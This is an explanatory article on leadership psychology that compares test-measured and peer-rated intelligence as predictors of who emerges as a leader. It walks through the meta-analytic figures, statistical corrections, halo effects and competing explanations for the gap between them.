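# Measured and perceived intelligence as predictors of who becomes a leader

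## Measured intelligence, perceived intelligence and leader emergence

Leadership research in psychology grew out of the idea that leaders differ from their followers, and much of it has been a search for the traits that set them apart. Intelligence is an obvious candidate, and researchers have measured it both by testing people and by asking others how intelligent they are. The correlation between test scores and who comes to lead a group is about .2, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation is much higher for other people's ratings, at about .6.

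People who do well on intelligence tests are only slightly more likely than others to become leaders, while people who seem intelligent to others are much more likely to. This may or may not mean that groups follow whoever seems intelligent and hardly care whether that person is. If it does, it would matter for how companies pick managers and for how much influence a very capable AI system could gain over people. Judging this interpretation requires knowing how the researchers obtained each number.

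### Two ways of measuring intelligence

*Measured intelligence* is a person's score on a standardised test of reasoning or general mental ability, such as the Wonderlic Personnel Test or Raven's Progressive Matrices.

The Wonderlic is a short test that employers often give to job applicants. The Government of Canada's *Candidate Handbook* (2008) describes 50 questions of increasing difficulty and a limit of 12 minutes, which works out at a little over 14 seconds per question, with no calculator. The questions are a mixture: number series, scrambled sentences, pairs of words to compare, small logic puzzles, arithmetic problems in the form of a story. An item in the same style would be: what comes next in the series 3, 6, 5, 10, 9, 18? (The rule is to double and then subtract one, so the answer is 17.)

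Raven's matrices use no words. *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) describes each problem as a grid of three rows and three columns, with a figure in every cell except the bottom right and eight candidate figures underneath. Suppose every row contains a circle, a square and a triangle in some order, and the figures contain one dot in the left column, two in the middle and three in the right. If the bottom row begins with a square and a triangle, the missing figure is a circle with three dots. Some of the wrong answers fit only part of the pattern, such as a circle with two dots, so a person who spots only one rule can still find a plausible answer. Harder problems have more rules, or rules that are harder to see.

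Carpenter and colleagues studied what separates good solvers from weaker ones by tracking students' eye movements, having them talk through their solutions, and building two computer programs, one that performed like the median student and one that performed like the best. The good solvers were mainly better at working out abstract rules and keeping track of many sub-goals at once. Both abilities are also used outside puzzles with shapes. People who do well on Raven's matrices tend to do well on other complex reasoning tests, including verbal and numerical ones, which is why psychologists treat a single score as a sign of general ability.

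A person takes both tests alone and in silence, and could get a top score without ever having persuaded anyone.

*Perceived intelligence* is how intelligent other people rate a person to be. Instead of giving the person a test, researchers ask people who have met him, watched him or worked with him to rate him on a numerical scale, and usually average the ratings. Raters rely on whatever they noticed, which might be the quality of the person's suggestions but might equally be his vocabulary or how sure he sounded. A brilliant student who says little can therefore be rated lower than a fluent one with ordinary test scores.

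### Becoming a leader and being a good one

*Leader emergence* is the process by which members of a group come to see a person as their leader, name him as one, or simply follow him. The review article *Leadership Emergence* (2024) stresses that this depends on the people involved, how they interact and the setting, and criticizes researchers for too often treating it as determined in advance by a person's qualities. In practice, researchers mostly record perception. Prüfer's doctoral thesis, *Emergence of Leadership* (2019), notes that the traditional measure is whether other people find someone leader-like, and that these people typically know little about how well he performs.

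*Leader effectiveness* is how well someone who already leads does the job. Ideally, researchers would measure it by the group's results, such as a department's profit. More often, as Prüfer observes, they ask the leader's superiors, colleagues or subordinates for a rating, so the measure also depends on perception. Studies of effectiveness compare leaders across groups, whereas studies of emergence compare members of the same group.

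Leader emergence and leadership effectiveness differ often enough that *A theoretical integration of leader emergence and leadership effectiveness* (2023) uses the term "over-emergence" for, roughly, a person gaining more of a leading role than his effectiveness warrants, and "under-emergence" for the reverse. The figures of .2 and .6 are both about emergence. Even if test scores had no bearing on who becomes a leader, clever people might still lead better once they had the job.

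### A leaderless group discussion from start to finish

Much of the evidence on emergence comes from a design called the *leaderless group discussion*. Researchers put a few people in a room, give them a task and appoint nobody to run it. Brunell, Gentry and colleagues (2008), in *Leader Emergence*, ran a typical one with 408 psychology students in groups of four. (Their interest was in narcissism, an inflated view of oneself combined with a wish for admiration, but the procedure is much the same whatever trait a researcher cares about.)

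The students first filled in personality questionnaires. Then they moved to another room and sat at desks in a circle, where each found a packet about a shipwreck. The packet described the island's habitat and a scenario in which the captain was unconscious and the party had saved 15 items. Each student ranked the items alone by importance for survival. The four then compared their lists and had to agree on a single ranking. Nobody was in charge, so any direction in the discussion had to come from one of them.

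Afterwards, each student rated every member of the group, including themselves, on six statements such as "Group member #1 assumed a leadership role in the group", using a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). A student's emergence score was the average of the three partners' ratings. The researchers kept self-ratings separate, and these correlated only weakly with the partners' ratings (.23).

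Answers to the shipwreck task can also be judged for quality. An instructor at a Norwegian military survival school had ranked the same 15 items, and Brunell and colleagues scored each list by how much it differed from his. On average, the groups' joint lists were somewhat closer to the expert's than the students' own lists were. Students whose own lists were closer to the expert's got slightly higher leadership ratings from their partners, a correlation of .11. The scores measure knowledge of what to save from a shipwreck, and intelligence only indirectly, but the correlation suggests that group members noticed competence to some extent.

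Some studies use a task with no right answer. In another study by Brunell and colleagues, for example, students played a committee choosing a director for a student union. Other studies replace the partners' ratings with those of trained observers, whose judgement isn't affected by taking part in the task. But Prüfer argues that ratings of this kind may partly reflect the rater's own idea of what a leader is like, and she prefers to record what people do in the group.

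In this design, a researcher can measure intelligence by adding a Wonderlic test or a set of matrix problems to the questionnaires at the start, or can measure perceived intelligence by asking participants at the end how intelligent each of the others is. The four strangers take the test before they have spoken to one another. They rate one another's intelligence after watching one another lead or follow, on the same form as their leadership ratings.

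### What a correlation of .2 or .6 means

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities are related across a group of people. At 0, knowing someone's test score doesn't help predict their leadership rating, while at 1, ratings rise with scores along a straight line. Values in between are hard to interpret intuitively, and the labels "weak" and "strong" don't help much.

A more concrete way to express it is to pick two people at random and ask how often the one with the higher test score is also the one with the higher leadership rating. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, derived the conversion. If both quantities follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) and vary together in the way that standard statistical models assume, then

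chance = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The reasoning behind it is geometric. Plot each pair of people as a point, with the difference between their test scores on the horizontal axis and the difference between their leadership ratings on the vertical one. If the two quantities are unrelated, the points scatter evenly over the four quarters of the graph. In two of those quarters the same person is ahead on both counts, so that happens half the time. A positive correlation stretches the cloud of points along the diagonal and moves some of them into those two quarters, and the share it adds is arcsin(*r*)/π.

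For *r* = .19 the arcsine is .191. Dividing by π gives .061, and the chance is about 56%. For *r* = .60 the arcsine is .644, which adds .205 and brings the chance to about 70%. A few other values give some sense of the scale:

| Correlation | Chance that the person higher on one is higher on the other | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | two unrelated quantities |
| .11 | 54% | accuracy in the shipwreck task and partners' leadership ratings |
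| .19 | 56% | intelligence test score and leader emergence |
| .40 | 63% | heights of fathers and sons |
| .60 | 70% | rated intelligence and leader emergence |
| .90 | 86% | two quantities that nearly coincide |

The heights come from data that the statistician Karl Pearson published in 1896. Wuensch (2015) uses them as an illustration in *CL*, a teaching note on the method. If one man is taller than another, the odds are 63 to 37 that his son is taller than the other man's son. Most people have a rough sense of how reliably tall fathers have tall sons. Compared with the link between fathers' and sons' heights, the link between test scores and leadership is a good deal weaker, and the link between rated intelligence and leadership is stronger.

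Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) cite research in which people found probabilities of this kind easier to understand, and more useful, than the traditional statistics. Wuensch is less sure that the conversion makes things clearer, since people without statistical training have odd ideas about probability too. It does change how large the gap between the two predictors looks. Statisticians often square a correlation to get the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other. By that measure, test scores account for about 4% of the differences in leadership and ratings of intelligence for 36%, a ninefold or tenfold gap. For pairs of people, predictions from test scores are right 6 percentage points more often than a coin toss, and predictions from ratings 20 points more often. Both descriptions are correct, but the second is closer to what a person would notice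 in life. It also shows that even predictions from ratings are wrong about three times in ten.

A correlation between rated intelligence and leadership does not show why the two go together. People may follow those they think intelligent, they may think someone intelligent because that person led, or a third factor, such as talking a lot, may produce both impressions.

### How many studies become one figure

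The figures of .2 and .6 come from *meta-analysis*, a method for combining the results of many studies of the same question. The researcher searches for every study that measured both quantities, takes the correlation and the number of participants from each, and averages the correlations, usually giving larger studies more weight. For example, if three hypothetical studies with 50, 200 and 150 people found correlations of .35, .15 and .20, the average weighted by number of participants would be .19.

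Pooling studies helps because small studies are noisy. With 100 participants and a true correlation of .19, chance could easily produce a result anywhere from about 0 to .38, so one team could report that intelligence is unrelated to leadership and another that it matters a fair amount, without either making a mistake. Reviewers who read such studies one by one can conclude that there is no pattern. According to Prüfer, influential reviews in 1948 and 1959 concluded that no personal trait was reliably linked to leadership, and interest in the question faded until later researchers pooled the same data and found a link between intelligence and leadership.

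Meta-analysts usually adjust the average for known imperfections in the measurements, which can change it noticeably. But averaging only cancels errors that differ from study to study. If raters in most studies judged people's intelligence just after watching them take charge, any inflation this causes will remain in the average, however many studies it includes.

The comparison between .2 and .6 is hard to interpret because it sets a test that a person took alone, before the group met, against an opinion that other people formed during or after the events it is supposed to predict. The gap might mean that groups reward the appearance of intelligence, but it might also come partly or wholly from how researchers collected the two numbers. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that only the appearance of intelligence matters for becoming a leader.

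## What the meta-analyses found

The figures of .2 and .6 both come from an article published in 2004. Stogdill and Mann, who wrote the discouraging reviews of 1948 and 1959, had only weak studies to review. Researchers at the time rarely measured the same trait the same way twice, as House and Aditya (1997) point out in *The social scientific study of leadership*, and they published little about the quality of their measures.

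### From no pattern to a correlation of .50

Lord, De Vader and Alliger returned to the question in 1986 with meta-analysis. They argued that other authors had misread the two reviews. Stogdill and Mann had looked at who emerges as a leader, but textbooks cited them as evidence that traits don't affect how well leaders perform. (Mann's title contained the words "Performance in Small Groups", which can't have helped.)

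Lord and his co-authors pooled 18 correlations for intelligence. The average was .37, or .50 after statistical corrections. At .50, the more intelligent of two people is also the more leader-like in two cases out of three, which is a strong result for a psychological trait. They found that differences in method could explain most of the disagreement between studies, so intelligence might matter about equally in most settings.

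All 18 correlations used other people's perceptions to measure leadership. The .50 therefore measures how strongly intelligence is related to being seen as a leader, and it doesn't measure whether intelligent leaders get better results.

### The 2004 meta-analysis

In *Intelligence and leadership*, Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) combined 151 independent samples from 96 sources, with 40,652 people in total. They found an average correlation of .17 between intelligence and leadership. Correcting for unreliable measures raised it to .21, and correcting for range restriction as well raised it to .27. They concluded that the relationship is considerably weaker than psychologists had thought.

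These overall figures combine tests of intelligence with ratings of it, and results on who becomes a leader with results on who leads well. Later authors have sometimes overlooked this. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011), in *Trait and Behavioral Theories of Leadership*, cite the .21 as a result about leadership effectiveness, although about half of the correlations behind it concern who becomes a leader.

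The separate figures are more useful:

| How researchers measured intelligence | How they measured leadership | Number of correlations | Corrected for unreliability | Also corrected for range restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by other people | Emergence | 9 | .60 | .65 |
| Tests | Emergence | 65 | .19 | .25 |
| Tests | Effectiveness, as rated by others | 64 | .15 | .17 |
| Tests | Effectiveness, by the group's objective results | 14 | .25 | .33 |

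The estimate is .19 for measured intelligence, based on 65 correlations, and .60 for perceived intelligence, based on 9. The bottom row gets less attention but matters at least as much for interpreting this gap, because test scores predict how well a leader's group performs at least as well as they predict who becomes the leader.

### How the corrections work

No measure is perfectly consistent. A person who takes a reasoning test on two different days gets two somewhat different scores, and two observers of the same discussion give somewhat different leadership ratings. *Reliability* is a number between 0 and 1 for how far such repeated measurements agree. The random part of each measurement has nothing to do with the random part of the other, so it dilutes any correlation between them. Charles Spearman published a formula for undoing the dilution in 1904:

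corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

In the 2004 data, the average reliabilities were .88 and .77. Dividing .17 by the square root of their product, about .82, gives .21.

The result is an estimate of how strongly intelligence and leadership would correlate if researchers could measure both without error. That's the right quantity for questions about what makes people leaders. But an employer who wants to pick future leaders has to use a real test, which has errors, so the useful figure for that purpose is between .17 and .21.

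Range restriction is a different problem. If everyone in a discussion group has an IQ between 110 and 120, differences in intelligence can have little effect on who leads, so the correlation will be low even if intelligence matters a great deal in the population. To correct for this, researchers need *u*, the ratio of the sample's standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) to the population's. Judge and colleagues took the population's standard deviation from the norms in test manuals. A *u* of .835 means that the sample has a standard deviation of about 12.5 IQ points instead of the usual 15.

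The standard formula, with *U* for 1/*u*, is:

corrected correlation = *rU* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

Here *r* is .21 and *U* is about 1.20. The numerator is .251 and the denominator is 1.01, so the corrected correlation is about .25.

That is a little below the published .27, probably because Judge and colleagues corrected each study separately, and the correction grows faster than the narrowing does. Suppose two studies both found a correlation of .21, one with 60% of the normal spread and the other with 107%. Their average *u* is .835. Correcting them separately raises the first correlation to .34 but lowers the second only to .20, for an average of .27.

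The correlation between test scores and leader emergence is .19 with one of the two corrections and .25 with both, so two authors can correctly cite different numbers for the same finding. All the correlations in the previous section use one correction.

### Why the estimate fell after 1986

Lord and his co-authors had few studies, and the average of only 18 correlations can easily be too high by chance. They also defined intelligence loosely. Some of their studies used school grades, which depend on diligence and teachers' opinions of a pupil as well as on reasoning ability. Others, covering nearly a quarter of all the participants, used people's ratings of one another's intelligence.

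For a rough estimate of how much the ratings contributed, suppose a quarter of the participants come from studies where the true correlation is .60 and the rest from studies where it is .19. The average is then .29, or .35 with the range-corrected figures of .65 and .25. Mixing in ratings would therefore raise the estimate by about .10, less than half of the difference between .25 and .50. Grades and chance would have to account for the rest.

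Publication bias may also have played a part. Judge and colleagues found higher correlations in published studies than in unpublished ones. Journals tend to prefer clear positive results, so a meta-analysis that relies on published work will usually overestimate a relationship. Their average includes unpublished studies, which makes it more trustworthy on this point, though they could not include studies they didn't know about.

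The older, higher correlation of .50 was partly based on perceived intelligence, so citing it as the correlation between being intelligent and becoming a leader mixes up measured and perceived intelligence.

### How firm the .60 is

The average rests on only nine correlations, and they varied widely, with a standard deviation of .27 after correction. If the true values follow a normal distribution, 80% of them lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the average, or between about .25 and .95. In settings at the low end of that range, the person who seems more intelligent would be the more leader-like of a pair 58% of the time, and ratings of intelligence would predict leadership hardly better than a test does. In settings at the high end, the figure would be 90%, and ratings of intelligence would be almost the same thing as ratings of leadership.

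The average is less uncertain than the value in any one setting. Dividing .27 by the square root of nine gives a standard error of .09, so if the nine studies are a fair sample, the average is roughly between .4 and .8. Even .4 is twice the figure for test scores, so a gap of some size is very likely real. But .60 is not a precise estimate, and the value in any particular office or classroom may well differ from it.

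A more serious weakness is that none of the nine studies measured leadership objectively. Each compared opinions of a person's intelligence with opinions of that person's leadership, and the same people may often have supplied both. The table also has no row that pairs ratings of intelligence with a group's objective performance, so the data can't be used to check whether perceived intelligence predicts a leader's results.

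It's also unclear what the range-corrected .65 means, because there are no norms for how widely colleagues' ratings of intelligence vary in the general population, as there are for test scores. The .60 is therefore safer to use.

### Test scores and the group's results

The 14 correlations between leaders' test scores and their groups' objective results suggest that more intelligent people lead somewhat better once they have the job. The average correlation is .25, slightly higher than the .19 for emergence and clearly higher than the .15 for rated effectiveness. Correcting for range restriction raises these to .33, .25 and .17, which leaves the order unchanged.

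We should expect a low correlation between test scores and emergence even when people have excellent judgement, because most of what makes a good leader isn't reasoning ability. If test scores correlate .25 with leading well, then a group that foresaw perfectly how well each member would lead, and gave members influence accordingly, would show a correlation of .25 between test scores and influence, compared with .19 in real groups.

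The comparison is rough, since the .25 reflects differences between the leaders of different groups and the .19 reflects differences within a group. But it undercuts the idea that .19 is low enough to show that groups ignore intelligence.

The .25 has its own problems, and later work has both supported and contradicted it. *Great man or great myth?* (Hoffman, Woehr and colleagues, 2011) pooled 187 studies of what distinguishes effective leaders, covering 25 traits and skills. On average, these correlated more strongly with ratings of effectiveness (.29) than with objective measures (.21). Self-confidence, dominance and charisma followed this pattern, but cognitive ability was among the exceptions, correlating more strongly with objective measures. We would expect this if raters overestimate the effectiveness of confident, charismatic leaders and underestimate that of clever ones. However,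 Hoffman and colleagues searched much of the same literature as Judge and colleagues, so their results are only partly independent confirmation.

DeRue and colleagues got a very different result. They pooled six studies of leaders' intelligence and group performance, with a total sample of 291, and found a correlation of just .04. Their 90% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true average, runs from −.07 to .16 and leaves out .25 altogether. (They also report .15 for intelligence and leader effectiveness, but they took that figure from the 2004 meta-analysis, so it adds no new evidence.)

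The results may clash because the two teams measured different things. DeRue and colleagues' category of group performance includes assessments of how well a group did its task, which need not be objective in the way a sales figure is. The difference could also be due to chance, since six studies with an average sample of about 49 can't settle much. Given the 14 correlations in 2004 and a similar pattern in Hoffman and colleagues' larger collection, a modest positive relationship seems more likely than none. Still, .25 could easily be too high. If the true figure were close to .04, the argument about the ideal group would reverse, and real groups would be giving intelligent members more influence than their contribution as leaders justifies.

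The 2004 results appear contradictory because the abstract and the table make different comparisons. The abstract reports that intelligence correlated equally well with objective and perceptual measures of leadership, while the table has .25 for objective results and .15 for rated effectiveness. The abstract covers leadership as a whole, so its perceptual measures also include emergence, where the correlations are higher. The difference appears only in the narrower comparison between objective results and ratings of people who already lead.

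### Stress and directive leaders

The correlation of .21 is an average, so intelligence could matter a great deal in some situations and hardly at all in others. Judge and colleagues tested two conditions that might make this difference, both taken from *cognitive resource theory*, an account of leadership that the psychologist Fred Fiedler developed in the 1980s.

Fiedler's theory holds that a leader's intelligence helps a group mainly because intelligent leaders make better plans and decisions. A good plan is useless if the leader doesn't share it, so intelligence should matter more when the leader is directive, meaning that he tells people what to do, than when he leaves decisions to the group. It should also matter less under stress, because a leader who is worried about a hostile boss or a looming failure focuses on the worry instead of the problem and falls back on habit and experience.

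The 2004 results agreed with both predictions. Intelligence was more strongly related to leadership when leaders were directive and when they were under little stress.

A natural reading of these results is that intelligence works through what leaders do with it, but they also fit the view that only appearances count. Giving directions displays a leader's intelligence to everyone in the room in a way that sitting back doesn't, and a person under stress may seem less clever than he is. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know whether the groups with intelligent, directive leaders got better results or merely thought more highly of their leaders.

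### Whether the range corrections are too large

In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, several prominent researchers (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argue that meta-analysts have routinely overcorrected for range restriction, including in the researchers' own earlier work. They focus on how well tests and interviews used in hiring predict job performance, but the statistics are the same for leadership.

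Sackett and colleagues argue that the right correction depends on how the sample's range of scores became narrow. If a company hires the better-scoring half of its applicants on a test, the spread of scores among those hired is 60% of the spread among applicants, and a researcher studying them should raise the observed correlation by about two thirds. If the company instead hires the better half by interview, and interview performance correlates .5 with test scores, 92% of the spread remains and the right correction is about 9%. They found no common selection method that correlates above about .5 with ability tests, so the correction should nearly always be small in studies that test existing employees.

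Meta-analysts, however, often had information about the spread of test scores only from studies that tested applicants, and applied the same correction to all studies. One European meta-analysis of ability tests covered 120 studies, but estimates of how much the range of scores had narrowed were available for only 20. Applying these estimates to the whole set and correcting for unreliable performance ratings raised the correlation from .29 to .62. Yet 78% of the studies had tested people who already had the job. Sackett and colleagues recommend making no range correction where there's no trustworthy information about such studies.

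*To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, a reply disputing the recommendation, calls it "sensational" and points out that most of their revised figures are in effect uncorrected. Their case relies on the premise that most studies in the older meta-analyses tested existing employees.

The criticism is relevant to the leadership figures but does not invalidate them. Their correction, from .21 to .27, is much smaller than the one in the European example. Its use of test manuals is a weakness, because the norms in a manual may describe the whole workforce, whose scores vary more than those of applicants for any one job. Sackett and colleagues cite research in which the spread among applicants was about 10% smaller than in the workforce. If the same were true of the people who might have joined the leadership studies, a *u* of .835 would become .93, and the one-step correction would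 raise .21 to .23 instead of .25.

For student samples, however, a *u* of .835 looks realistic. Sackett and colleagues report data from 174 American colleges and universities, where applicants' scores on the SAT, an admissions test, had on average 1.2 times the spread of enrolled students' scores, which gives a *u* of .83. Scores on a separate reasoning test would narrow somewhat less, since the colleges didn't select on it, but students still vary less than the public.

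Statistics can't determine which population a leadership researcher is interested in. In hiring, it is clearly the applicants. But groups in ordinary life are rarely random samples of the population, since engineers work with other engineers and students with other students. For predicting who will lead such a group, the uncorrected spread of ability is the relevant one, so .19 is a better guide than .25. The higher figure applies to groups that include people of all abilities, as a jury might.

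The gap between the correlations for tests and ratings is about .40 with or without the range correction. The correlations are .25 for tests and .65 for ratings with it, and .19 and .60 without it. If the average reliabilities apply to both rows, also removing the correction for unreliability gives raw correlations of about .16 and .49. The corrections raise both correlations by similar factors, so they can't explain why ratings of intelligence look three times as predictive as test scores.

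### Later estimates

Most meta-analyses since 2004 have dealt with related questions. *Motivation to lead*, by Badura, Grijalva and colleagues, combined 100 studies on why some people want to lead. *Who emerges as a leader?*, by Ensari, Riggio and colleagues, is closer to the evidence described here. It covered 45 studies of leaderless group discussions, with 196 estimates of how individual differences relate to who emerges as leader. The 2004 figures are still the ones to use for comparing test scores with ratings of intelligence.

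Extraversion, the tendency to be outgoing and talkative, predicts rated effectiveness better than intelligence test scores do (.31 against .15 in the comparison by DeRue and colleagues). In *Personality and Leadership*, Javalagi, Newman and Li (2024) analyzed 116 samples on effectiveness and found that extraversion predicts it more strongly in collectivist societies, which highly value interdependence within the group.

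A correlation also measures only a straight-line relationship, so it would partly miss a pattern in which leadership ratings rise with intelligence and then fall at very high scores, as they may among managers. Modest averages such as .15 and .19 are therefore compatible with intelligence mattering a good deal over part of the range. They are much harder to reconcile with the earlier figure of .50, or with the claim that the most intelligent person in a group usually becomes its leader.

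## Four explanations of the gap and how to tell them apart

Suppose four students have just finished the shipwreck task, and Anna's three partners rate her highly for both intelligence and leadership. At least four things could have happened:

- Her ability showed. Anna made good suggestions, so her partners thought her clever and followed her for that reason.
- Leading made her look clever. Anna took charge because she happened to pick up the pen, and her partners assumed that anyone running a discussion must be bright.
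- Something else created both impressions. Anna talked a lot and sounded sure of herself, which made her seem clever and also made her seem like a leader.
- The same people filled in both ratings. Her partners liked Anna and gave her good marks on every question.

Any of these would produce a high correlation between rated intelligence and rated leadership, and more than one can be true of the same group. They differ in how much Anna's ability mattered. If she led because she held the pen, a less intelligent student holding it would have received the same ratings.

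### The belief that leaders are intelligent

People have ideas about what a leader is like before they meet one. Psychologists call these ideas *implicit leadership theories*. According to *The Development of Implicit Leadership Theories During Childhood* (Escobar Vega, Billsberry and colleagues, 2024), they influence whom adults accept as a leader. These ideas usually include intelligence. In *A test of leadership categorization theory*, Lord, Foti and De Vader (1984) had one group of people list the attributes of 11 types of leader, in fields such as business and sport, and another group rate how typical of a leader each attribute was. Intelligence was typical of leaders in 10 of the 11 fields.

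*Implicit Leadership Theories* (Ho, 2012) describes two further findings from that research. People rated an attribute faster the more typical of leaders it was, which suggests that typical attributes come to mind more easily. When the researchers varied how typical a fictional manager's behaviour was, this changed how much of a leader people thought he was and how much responsibility they gave him for what happened.

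People who believe that leaders are intelligent may start to treat someone as a leader because he seems clever. They may also assume that someone already in charge is intelligent, without having seen evidence of it.

There is some evidence for both. The paper *Looking Down* reports that people who show contempt or compassion look more like leaders because both emotions make them seem more intelligent. Showing contempt is weak evidence of intelligence, so perceived intelligence would be leading to leadership here without much help from ability.

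*Job Characteristics and Biases in Subordinates Appraisals of Managers* (1993) supports the opposite direction, in which the role itself makes a manager look better. In its experiment, 216 students worked in 72 groups of three, and the researchers varied how complex the manager's task was, how complex the subordinates' tasks were, and how many orders the manager gave. Subordinates' appraisals of the manager depended on how complex his task was compared with theirs, and in at least some conditions managers who had to give more orders got better appraisals. Students were assigned to groups at random, so the managers who gave more orders shouldn't have been abler on average.

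Memory can add to the effect. In *Reconsidering the accuracy of follower leadership ratings*, Hansbrough, Lord and Schyns (2015) review research in which observers reported behaviour that they had never seen but that fitted their idea of a leader. They argue that human memory evolved to make sense of social situations rather than to keep an exact record of who did what. Knowing that a group did well or badly can also distort people's judgement of how it behaved, according to research that Martell, Guzzo and Willis (1995) discuss in *A Methodological and Substantive Note on the Performance-Cue Effect*. A student who hears that her group came first may therefore remember its leader as more intelligent than he was.

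It's less clear how much these beliefs matter for ratings of real leaders. Ho measured how readily people associate particular traits with leaders and, taking the traits one at a time, found almost no relation to how the same people rated leadership. (Grouping people by their whole set of expectations gave different results.)

### Traits that matter and traits that seem to

In *Predictors of leadership*, John Antonakis (2009) addresses this problem with *ascription-actuality trait theory*, which describes two routes from a trait to success as a leader. On the actuality route, the trait helps someone lead well, for example by giving them better technical or social skills. On the ascription route, observers merely believe that the trait goes with good leadership, and they make someone a leader because of it.

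One of Antonakis's examples is height, which correlates .24 with leader emergence, about as strongly as intelligence test scores do. Height also correlates .18 with performance, though few people would say that being tall makes anyone better at planning. Antonakis suggests that a trait that at first only seems to matter can come to affect performance. In his account, others treat tall people with more respect, the respect makes them more confident, and the confidence makes them more effective.

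A trait may also help people lead well without getting them chosen, because observers don't see the connection. Antonakis thinks this is partly true of intelligence. He infers from the higher correlation for objective results in the 2004 meta-analysis that observers aren't very impressed by smart people.

Observers might be very impressed by people they think are smart but be bad at telling who is. The correlation between test scores and leadership would be low in that case too, so a low correlation doesn't show that intelligence fails to impress them.

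### The halo effect and same-rater bias

The psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920) noticed the problem with asking one person for several ratings. The American army had superiors rate their officers separately for physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character. Thorndike found that the superiors apparently couldn't judge these qualities independently. They thought of a man as rather good or rather inferior, and this general feeling influenced each rating. Psychologists still use his word for this, the *halo effect*.

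The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* quotes some of Thorndike's figures, from a single judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated .58 with his ratings of leadership, close to the .60 in the 2004 meta-analysis. But they also correlated .64 with his ratings of character and .51 with his ratings of physique, and the cadets' actual intelligence and physique were probably not that closely related.

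A simple model gives an idea of how much of the .58 could be halo. If a share *h* of the variation in both ratings comes from one general impression, and the rest of each rating is independent of it, then

correlation between the ratings = *h* + (1 − *h*) × correlation without the halo

If intelligence and physique were in fact unrelated among the cadets, *h* would have to be .51. If the halo affected ratings of leadership equally, the correlation between intelligence and leadership without the halo would be (.58 − .51) / .49, or about .14. That is close to what researchers find with intelligence tests. The ratings came from one judge a century ago, so the agreement may be luck, but they show that a correlation near .60 need not reflect a strong relationship between two traits when one person rated both.

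Averaging several people's ratings reduces this bias. Hansbrough and colleagues cite a study of subordinates' ratings of their leaders' people skills, such as motivating and listening to others, in which 62% of the variation came from peculiarities of the individual rater. If all raters agree on the other 38%, averaging three raters cuts the variation from their peculiarities to a third, which is about 35% of the variation in the averaged ratings. Even if all of that carried over from one rating to the other, the correlation without it would have to be about .38 to produce .60. So in groups like Anna's, this bias could account for a good part of the .60 but probably not all of it.

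Averaging doesn't remove an impression that all the raters share, though. If Anna's three partners all found her charming, their average rating is as biased as each individual one. Differences in how generous raters are can also inflate the correlation when each leader is rated by different people, as in most offices. Hansbrough and colleagues think that agreeable people tend to credit a leader with good behaviour whether or not it happened, so a manager with agreeable subordinates will tend to get high ratings for everything.

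Same-rater bias can't have inflated the correlation of .19 between test scores and emergence, because the intelligence score comes from a test. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the bias has inflated the correlation for perceived intelligence.

### What each explanation implies about accuracy

The explanations lead to different predictions about a third correlation, *judgement accuracy*, which is the correlation between people's intelligence and how intelligent others think they are. If one variable affects a second, and the second affects a third, the correlation between the first and third is the product of the other two correlations, provided that the relationships are linear and nothing else connects the first and third.

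If ability affects leadership only by making people look able, the correlation between test scores and leadership (.19) must equal the correlation between test scores and perceived intelligence times the correlation between perceived intelligence and leadership (.60). The correlation between test scores and perceived intelligence, which measures how accurately people judge intelligence, must then be .19/.60, or about .32. At that accuracy, people would correctly pick the more intelligent of two group members about 60% of the time.

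If people instead infer intelligence from leadership, test scores are related to perceived intelligence only through leadership. Accuracy is then .19 × .60, or about .11, so raters would pick the more intelligent of two people 54% of the time. They would do better than chance only because intelligent people lead slightly more often.

A third factor such as talkativeness would have to be strongly related to both ratings to explain the .60 correlation between them. If it correlates equally with each and is the only reason they go together, its correlation with each must be about .77, the square root of .60. A factor that correlates .50 with both ratings produces a correlation of only .25 between them. To explain the .19, the factor must also be related to ability. A correlation of about .25 between the factor and test scores would be enough (.25 × .77 = .19), and accuracy would then also be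 .19, since the factor affects both ratings equally.

| Explanation, if it were the only one | Judgement accuracy it implies | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability shows, and groups follow those who look able | .32 | Making someone look cleverer doesn't gain him influence |
| Leading makes people look clever | .11 | Ratings made before anyone has led predict who will lead |
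| A third factor raises both ratings | .19 | The ratings still go together among people who are equal on that factor |
| The same raters supply both ratings | no particular value | The correlation is as high when different people supply them |

The accuracy of .32 matters most for the question of whether groups care about real ability. Suppose a group wants to follow its most intelligent member and gives influence strictly according to how intelligent each person seems. If members' judgments of intelligence correlate at .32 with test scores, influence will correlate at 1 with perceived intelligence but at only .32 with test scores. That gap is wider than the one in real groups, although everyone in this group is trying to follow ability.

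So we should expect a gap between the two correlations if groups try to follow intelligent people but don't judge intelligence very well. The gap would disappear only if people judged intelligence perfectly. The gap alone is therefore not evidence that intelligence is irrelevant to becoming a leader.

These calculations are only illustrative, because the .19 and the .60 come from different sets of studies, with different people, tasks and questionnaires, and multiplying or dividing them assumes that both would hold in a single group. The .60 is also uncertain. If the true average were .40, accuracy would have to be about .48 under the explanation that ability shows and about .08 under the explanation that leading makes people look clever. If it were .80, the figures would be about .24 and .15. The two explanations' ranges don't overlap, so accuracy studies could be used to tell them apart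 if only one were true, but a mixture of them could produce almost any value in between. Since .19 and .60 are both corrected for unreliable measures, the accuracy figure would need the same correction for a fair comparison, and uncorrected figures should be somewhat lower.

Intelligence might also affect who becomes leader without affecting how intelligent others think that person is. A group can adopt Anna's plan because it is obviously right, and keep following her, without considering how intelligent she is. Accuracy could then be well below .32 even though Anna became leader because of her intelligence.

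### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Accuracy studies are most useful when the raters haven't seen the person lead. If strangers can judge people's intelligence accurately from something like a short recording of them talking about an unrelated topic, then ability is visible in ordinary behaviour, and raters in a group don't need to infer it from who is in charge. If strangers can't, any accuracy within groups probably comes from what happens in the discussion.

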